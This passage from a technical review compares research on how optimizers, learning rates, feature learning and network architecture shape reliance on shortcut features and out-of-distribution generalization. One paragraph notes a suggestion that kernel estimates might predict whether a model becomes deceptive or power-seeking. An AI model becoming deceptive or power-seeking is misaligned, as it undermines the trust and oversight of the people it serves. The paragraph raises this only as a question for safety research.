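The result also depends on the coordinates. In this example, every update for a unit with a positive output weight points within about 25 degrees of the $x_1$ axis. If we rotated the inputs by 45 degrees, both components of every such update would have the same sign, and sign updates would move all these units along the rotated axis. They would then learn the same straight boundary as gradient descent, whose result rotates with the data. This may be one reason Shah and colleagues, who applied a random rotation to their synthetic data, found extreme simplicity bias with several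 optimizers.

### Adam and SGD on data with shortcuts

The experiment closest to the setting of equally predictive features used handwritten digits with a small coloured patch. In training, the patch was red for every 0 and green for every 1 or 2, and in the test images the colours were reversed. A two-layer network reached 66.6% test accuracy with SGD and 86% with Adam. Its predictions matched a linear model's on 95.5% of test images when trained with SGD and 84% when trained with Adam.

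The paper also compares the two optimizers on six datasets in which the shortcut is only partly predictive. The table gives means and standard deviations over repeated runs. The first five rows show worst-group accuracy, and the last row, for the Boolean data of Qiu and colleagues, shows how well a retrained last layer correlates with the core rule.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
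| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% |
| Digits and vehicles, digit correct 95% of the time | 0.8 ± 0.4% | 14.2 ± 3.2% |
| Boolean features | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the differences between SGD and Adam are smaller than the variation between runs. The differences are much larger on the language datasets, but on CivilComments SGD also had a lower average accuracy (73.0% compared with 83.7%), so it may just have trained less well. MultiNLI is better evidence because the average accuracies were almost the same, at 80.2% and 81.8%. On the digits and vehicles, Adam still failed on most of the worst group. When the digit agreed with the label 99% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with SGD and 0.2% with Adam.

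The amount of tuning differed too. On Waterbirds and CelebA, SGD used a single setting from earlier work, while Adam had four combinations of learning rate and weight decay. On the language datasets, both optimizers had four combinations, but all of SGD's used a learning rate of 0.001. On the digits and vehicles, each optimizer had only one learning rate.

Only the comparison on Boolean features included a search over learning rates for both optimizers. Adam's advantage remained there, although its size depended on the initial weights. With three other initializations, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.79 for SGD and between 0.84 and 0.89 for Adam.

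### Large learning rates

The fixed learning rates matter because evidence from the same year suggests that the learning rate has a large effect on how much a network relies on shortcuts. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with many learning rates, up to the point where training became unstable. Larger rates reduced reliance on the shortcut in synthetic data, in coloured digits, and in images that paired a digit with a small photograph from one of ten classes. They also raised the worst-group accuracy on CelebA of a pre-trained vision transformer fine-tuned with AdamW.

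Most of these networks trained until they classified every training example correctly, so a worse fit at small learning rates doesn't explain the differences. The paper's main plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the trends but not their size. Large learning rates combined robustness and compressibility as well as or better than the other choices tested, including batch size, momentum and L2 penalties.

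Barsbey and colleagues propose that confident mistakes cause the effect. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut and misclassifies the minority examples that contradict it. A large learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in these mistakes. Under logistic loss, the minority examples then dominate training.

Suppose 10% of examples, the minority, contradict the shortcut, and the network gives them a margin of $-m$ and the rest a margin of $m$. The table shows the minority's share of the total logistic loss and of the total gradient factor from that loss.

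| Margin $m$ | Minority's share of the loss | Minority's share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 23% |
| 2.2 | 71% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

The equilibrium from the XOR task is at a margin of 2.2, where the two groups push the shortcut's weight equally hard in opposite directions. With small steps, a network that uses only the shortcut would gradually reach this equilibrium. Large steps can carry it past the equilibrium, and the minority group then pushes the weight back down. Barsbey and colleagues argue that with small learning rates, the network can instead keep the shortcut and memorize the minority examples.

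The paper's main evidence for this mechanism is a correlation. Across datasets, networks were more accurate on balanced test data when the minority's share of the batch loss had peaked higher during training. A more direct test of the cause would be to limit the loss on confident mistakes while keeping the learning rate large, and check whether the benefit disappears.

The mechanism is a form of reweighting that arises during training, so the earlier results of Zhai and colleagues suggest it would have little lasting effect on a network in the lazy regime. It also needs training examples that contradict the easy feature. The noiseless data of Shah and colleagues has none, so a large learning rate could not help in this way there. Sign updates don't have this limitation, because networks trained with them learned the bent boundary even with a loss that gives mistakes no extra influence.

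### When the simple feature is the right one

A preference for simple features helps under a distribution shift when the simple feature is the core feature and the complex ones change. In the randomization tests of Shah and colleagues, a network that uses only the linear feature remains perfectly accurate when all the slab features lose their connection with the label at test time. It does no better than guessing if the linear feature loses its connection instead.

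The same applies to the digits and vehicles. Ignoring the vehicle is a serious fault if the task is to recognize vehicles in new images, but an advantage if the task is to read the digit and the vehicles change. An optimizer that encourages the network to use both would reduce errors in the first case but could introduce them in the second. *The Rich and the Simple* therefore does not recommend Adam for every problem, and notes that simplicity bias can also improve in-distribution generalization.

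Using many features gives some protection when only a few fail. With 50 equally reliable features, a majority vote would still be correct if one became random. But if the linear feature were the only core feature and the other 49 reversed, the vote would be wrong and a network with an extreme simplicity bias would be right. Both classifiers label all validation data from the training distribution correctly, so that data can't show which one to choose.

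## Experiments that limit feature learning or replace SGD

The learning rate and optimizer can affect how much a network relies on a shortcut, but varying them doesn't show whether the network had to learn features, or use gradient descent at all, to behave as it did. Other experiments keep the data and architecture fixed and freeze the features, control how far the features move, or replace SGD with random sampling. Most measure accuracy on the training distribution, so we need a separate argument to apply their results to shifted data.

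### Linearized networks

A linearized ReLU network keeps its initial gradient features during training but, like the full network, is non-linear in its inputs. A gap between the two models therefore measures the effect of changing the features.

In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and a ResNet-18, along with a linearized version of each. In their main experiments, they labelled the same CIFAR-10 photographs in different ways to compare tasks of different difficulty.

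They predicted this difficulty from the eigenfunctions $\phi_j$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the network's initial NTK. If a target function $g$ has coefficient $c_j$ on $\phi_j$, its alignment with the kernel and its squared kernel norm are

$$\alpha(g)=\sum_j\lambda_jc_j^2,\qquad \|g\|_K^2=\sum_j\frac{c_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

A kernel method needs fewer examples to learn a target with a small norm. The norm is hard to estimate because it depends on the smallest eigenvalues, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used alignment instead. They proved that $\|g\|_K^2\ge1/\alpha(g)$ for a target of unit size. Low alignment therefore implies a large norm, but high alignment doesn't guarantee a small one. For example, a target split equally between eigenfunctions with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 has an alignment of about 0.5, so the lower bound is about 2, while the true squared norm is 50.5.

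Alignment still predicted the relative difficulty of the tasks well. In one series, each task labeled photographs by the sign of a single eigenfunction. Accuracy fell as the eigenvalue decreased, for both the networks and their linearized versions. The ResNet-18 also took longer to fit the later eigenfunctions, and its weights moved further. But the linearized models were much more accurate than the networks, whether training used SGD or Adam. When handwritten digits replaced the photographs, the accuracy curves of LeNet and its linearization crossed near the 500th eigenfunction.

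These tasks favour the kernel by design because their labels come from its eigenfunctions. They show that a full network can do worse than its linearization, but not how often this happens on ordinary tasks.

A second series of experiments used synthetic data in which a straight boundary separated the classes, and the boundary's direction varied from task to task. The kernel again predicted which directions the convolutional networks would learn more easily, but this time the full networks were far more accurate than the linearized ones. The kernel can therefore rank tasks by difficulty correctly without reliably predicting whether the full or the linearized network will be more accurate.

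A third task, CIFAR2, used ordinary image labels, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes split into two groups of five. Some networks clearly outperformed their linearizations, but mostly when the training set was large. With little data, the networks could fit the examples without changing their weights much, so the linear approximation remained accurate.

### How training changes the kernel

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then examined how the kernel changes as a network trains on CIFAR2. They projected the vector of training labels onto the 50 leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and divided the projection's length by that of the whole vector.

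| Measure | Fully connected | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative length before training | 26.0% | 25.8% | 22.7% |
| Relative length after training | 63.6% | 83.0% | 96.7% |
| Test accuracy | 67.6% | 75.0% | 81.4% |

Training changed the kernel so that the labels lay more in the directions that are learned fastest. In separate runs that used eigenfunctions as labels, the kernel's alignment with the target eigenfunction grew much more than its alignment with any other.

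The change in a network's kernel during training helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict the 400th eigenfunction and compared it with two linear models, one using the network's initial kernel and the other its kernel after training. The model with the trained kernel fitted the data much faster, but its test accuracy was much lower and close to the full network's. Since the two linear models differed only in their kernels, the learned kernel must have caused the loss of accuracy. Kernels taken after only a few passes through the data also performed much worse than the initial kernel. On CIFAR2, the kernel's change during training improved accuracy for some models.

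A kernel can fit the training labels well without using the core feature. On Waterbirds, a network could increase the similarity between two pictures of waterbirds because of the birds or because of the water behind them. Either change would raise alignment with the training labels, since the two features usually agree. Distinguishing the two cases would require a measurement that includes images where the bird and background disagree.

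The ranking result has also interested AI alignment researchers. In a roundup of papers on SGD's inductive biases, Quintin suggests that even noisy estimates from the NTK may be enough to determine whether a model ends up deceptive or power-seeking. The main obstacle, according to Quintin, is that nobody knows how to express such behaviour in terms of a kernel's eigenfunctions. The evidence is also limited because the experiments ranked tasks that networks learned separately, whereas the safety question is which of several behaviours a network will learn when all of them fit the same training data.

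### Controlling how far the features move

Linearization removes feature learning, but researchers can also adjust its amount by scaling the network's output. They subtract the initial output from the current output, multiply the difference by a factor $\beta$, and divide the loss by $\beta^2$ to keep the speed of learning comparable. Larger values of $\beta$ make training lazier, with less feature learning.

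A network with two weights shows how scaling up the output reduces the kernel's relative change during training. Let the output be $\beta(uv-1)$, with $u$ and $v$ both starting at 1. To fit a single label of 1, $uv$ must rise to $1+1/\beta$. The kernel is proportional to $u^2+v^2$, so it doubles when $\beta=1$ but rises by only 1% when $\beta=100$.

In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-11 (a convolutional network) and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at different values of this factor. They then trained a linear probe on each network's last hidden layer to recognize the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which shares no images with CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved as the networks entered the rich regime, at $\beta$ of about 10, then dropped sharply at $\beta$ of about 1. The output scale in this "ultra-rich" setting is ordinary, since a factor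 of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The CIFAR-100 test measures how well features transfer to new classes when a new classifier is trained on them. Chou and colleagues also tested keeping the classifier and changing the inputs, using CIFAR-10C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Accuracy on these images kept improving as training became richer, as it did on the original test images. The features from the richest training were therefore the best for corrupted images of familiar classes, even though they transferred poorly to new classes.

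A possible reason is that a network that separates ten classes very efficiently discards differences that don't help with those classes but would help with others. Chou and colleagues measured the shape of each class's cloud of representations by its radius $R$ (its spread relative to the distance of its centre from the origin) and its effective dimension $D$. The number of classes that a layer can separate, relative to its size, is roughly

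$$\frac{1+1/R^2}{D}.$$

With $D=10$, increasing the radius from 1 to 2 lowers this capacity from 0.2 to 0.125. The richest networks of both architectures lost accuracy on the new CIFAR-100 classes, but the clouds had a larger radius in VGG-11 and a higher dimension in ResNet-18. These measurements come from the representations of test images, so they are partly another measure of the poor accuracy and don't fully explain it.

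### Judging whether two new objects are the same

Feature learning has a clearer advantage when the rule concerns a relation between objects and the test objects are new. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks to decide whether two symbols are the same. Each symbol is a random vector with $d$ entries. The training pairs come from a fixed set of $L$ symbols, and every test pair uses new symbols.

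A network with four hidden units can nearly solve the task. For symbols $z_1$ and $z_2$, let $s$ be the sum of all entries of $z_1+z_2$ and let $t$ be the sum of all entries of $z_1-z_2$. The network computes

$$f(z_1,z_2)=|s|-\rho\,|t|,$$

with two ReLU units for each absolute value. If the symbols are the same, $t=0$ and the output is positive. If they differ, the output is negative with probability $\frac2\pi\arctan\rho$, which is 50% for $\rho=1$ and 94% for $\rho=10$. More units that compare the symbols in other directions can reduce the remaining errors.

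This solution needs hidden units whose weights on the two symbols are equal or opposite. Tong and Pehlevan proved that such weights maximize the average margin in a simplified network with quadratic activations and fixed output weights. In simulations, rich ReLU networks developed the same pattern, while lazy ones kept nearly all their random initial weights.

For rich networks, an approximate calculation gives a test accuracy of

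$$\frac12+\frac12\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(L^2-L)}{13(\pi-2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. This is about 91% for three training symbols and 97% for five, whatever the dimension of the symbols. For lazy networks, Tong and Pehlevan proved an upper bound on the error of order $e^{-L/d^2}$, so a number of symbols proportional to $d^2$ is enough. An upper bound alone cannot show that a lazy network needs that many, but the simulations agreed with this scaling.

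The new symbols come from the same random distribution as the training symbols, so the task becomes ordinary generalization as $L$ grows. But with only five symbols, a network could memorize which of the 25 ordered pairs match, which would not help with new symbols. Richness led the network to learn the general rule instead.

Image versions of the task gave similar results. Richer networks needed fewer training examples to compare unfamiliar bit patterns, and fewer training shapes to recognize a new shape after rotation. They also coped better with larger images. When networks had to decide whether two CIFAR-100 photographs from classes absent from training belonged to the same class, richer networks usually did better, but the richest one did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it overfitted the limited set of images and classes. Chou and colleagues also found that accuracy on unfamiliar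 CIFAR-100 classes dropped for the richest networks, although their networks learned a different task from different data.

### The amount of feature learning and its usefulness

*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that how much a network's features change is a poor predictor of how well it generalizes. The paper defines the usefulness of learned features as the test error of kernel regression with the NTK minus the test error of the network. On staircase functions, this gap became very large after about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and the kernel performed similarly up to about 10,000 examples.

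They then tested whether common measures of feature learning could distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks trained on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain nothing to generalize, so a measure that predicts generalization should differ between the two. The change in the NTK did not distinguish them on CIFAR-10. On the staircase functions, the NTK changed more for true labels with about 3,000 or more examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and left the test error largely unchanged.

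Measures based on the hidden layers were no better at predicting generalization. In one comparison with 20,000 examples, the last hidden layer of a network trained on shuffled labels showed the pattern expected of strong feature learning, but the network's test loss was 6.4. A network trained on the true labels reached a test loss of $2\times10^{-7}$ without showing this pattern.

These results show that a large change in features is not sufficient for generalization. But the gap on staircase functions is evidence that learned features can help greatly, and on the same-different task, making the network richer while keeping everything else fixed raised its accuracy. "Decoupled" therefore seems too strong a word. The shuffled-label results do rule out a general rule that more feature learning means better generalization, and ResNet-18's low accuracy on the kernel's eigenfunctions supports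 the same conclusion.

This applies even more to shifted data, since a feature that improves ID accuracy can lower OOD accuracy. Göring and colleagues compute their gap from ordinary test error. To measure usefulness under a shift, we would have to compute the same gap on shifted inputs, where it could have the opposite sign.

### Random weights that happen to fit the data

Other researchers question whether SGD contributes much to inductive bias. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. If the functions with the most settings are simple, a network with random weights is likely to compute a simple function, and the same may be true of random networks that fit the training data. On this view, SGD finds good solutions mainly because they take up most of the space of solutions.

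Let $P(f)$ be the probability that random weights produce the function $f$. Among functions that fit the training set $S$ exactly, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit. The data exclude the functions that don't fit and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so any preference among them comes from the architecture and the distribution of random weights.

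In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared this distribution with the functions that SGD finds. In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They used 10,000 training images and a million random starting points, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allow $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions.

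Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is impossible in practice. Mingard and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width. They also compared both methods with the infinite-width NTK.

| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the Gaussian process | 1.61% |
| SGD | 1.88% |
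| NTK | 1.69% |

SGD and random sampling mostly found the same functions. A set of 913 functions found by both accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method. The probabilities of individual functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is close agreement given that the average function has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The two distributions were also strongly correlated in experiments that used other optimizers, convolutional networks on clothing images, and a recurrent network on film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and that SGD makes second-order differences.

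The NTK did about as well as SGD on the digit task, so feature learning had little to add there. The Gaussian process also has a fixed kernel, so this comparison removes both SGD and feature learning. Its success shows that neither was necessary for good accuracy on these digits, but not that random sampling would match SGD on a task such as the staircase functions, where learned features make a large difference.

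A factor of ten can also matter a great deal in practice. If random sampling had a 5% chance of producing a classifier that relies on a shortcut and SGD had a 40% chance, the two probabilities would still agree to within a factor of ten.

### Sampling small networks directly

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) sampled networks without gradients and similarly argued that generalization can be explained without the implicit bias of gradient descent. This approach avoids the infinite-width approximation, but it takes so much compute that it is limited to small training sets. If random networks labelled examples by independent coin tosses, the chance of fitting 10 examples would be about one in a thousand, and the chance of fitting 20 would be about one in a million. Actual random networks are more likely than that to fit labels with a simple pattern, but the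 compute needed still rises steeply with the number of examples.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used small training sets to separate the bias of SGD from that of the architecture. They compared random networks with SGD-trained networks, all with zero training error. Increasing width improved generalization only in the SGD-trained networks, so they attribute this benefit to SGD. Increasing depth harmed generalization by similar amounts in both groups, so they attribute that harm to the architecture.

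The benefit of width is a counterexample to the view that SGD merely samples from the available solutions. If only SGD-trained networks improve with width, they must become less like the sampled networks as width increases. This need not contradict the digit experiment of Mingard and colleagues, which used 10,000 training examples. That many examples may constrain predictions on ordinary test images so tightly that SGD and sampling give nearly the same answers.

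Sagawa and colleagues found that wider networks did worse on minority groups. Accuracy on ordinary test data can't show whether SGD or the architecture causes this, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison on data that contains a shortcut.

### Agreement in distribution is not agreement under a shift

Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to 100 in-distribution test images, even if they would disagree on every shifted image. Matching labels on the test images therefore cannot establish that the networks agree out of distribution.

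The linear model with training data $x_2=2x_1$ and $y=x_1$ gives an exact example. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at $(0.2,\,0.4)$. Suppose we instead draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only those that fit the data. The result is

$$(w_1,w_2)=(0.2,\,0.4)+\frac{z}{\sqrt5}\,(2,-1),$$

where $z$ has a standard normal distribution. Every sampled model agrees with gradient descent on all inputs with $x_2=2x_1$, so no ID test could tell them apart. At the shifted input $(1,0)$, gradient descent always outputs 0.2, while the sampled outputs have a standard deviation of 0.89, and 41% of them are negative.

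The difference in this example comes entirely from the initial weights. If gradient descent started from weights drawn from the same normal distribution, it would leave their component along $(2,-1)$ unchanged and reproduce the sampled distribution exactly. Engineers usually start from small weights, which would bring the outputs at $(1,0)$ close to 0.2.

Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that averaging the predictions of carefully sampled Bayesian networks could work worse on shifted inputs than ordinary training. One cause they identified is a linear dependency among the training inputs, like $x_2=2x_1$ here. The data then don't constrain some combination of weights, so sampling leaves it random, which affects predictions when shifted inputs break the dependency. They tested averages over many networks, so their results don't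 settle how a single sampled network compares with a single trained one.

A direct test for shortcuts would use a training set small enough for random sampling, with a few minority examples. Researchers could then compare how often sampled and SGD-trained networks follow the shortcut when it reverses. Both groups would need the same architecture and initial weight distribution, since the linear example shows that a difference in initial scale can be mistaken for an effect of the optimizer.

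### Dividing the credit

The initial kernel explains some of the experimental results, and changes in the features during training explain others. The initial kernel predicts the relative difficulty of tasks before training begins, so this ordering depends largely on the architecture and initial weights. That kernel also includes the activation's non-linearity, which can be enough to cause feature contamination. Changes in the features explain why networks outperform their linearizations on CIFAR2 with enough data, why rich networks can compare new symbols after seeing only a few, and why results on the kernel's eigenfunctions are poor.

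The evidence for an effect of SGD itself is narrower. The clearest case is that width helped SGD-trained networks on small training sets but did not help randomly sampled networks with the same architecture and zero training error. Where SGD and sampling give similar results, as on the digits, the architecture and initial weights are enough to explain ordinary test accuracy. The scaling experiments can't separate the effect of SGD from that of feature learning, because every network in them learned by gradient descent.

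The contributions of feature learning and SGD are not additive, because the details of SGD can influence which features a rich network learns but have little effect in a lazy one.
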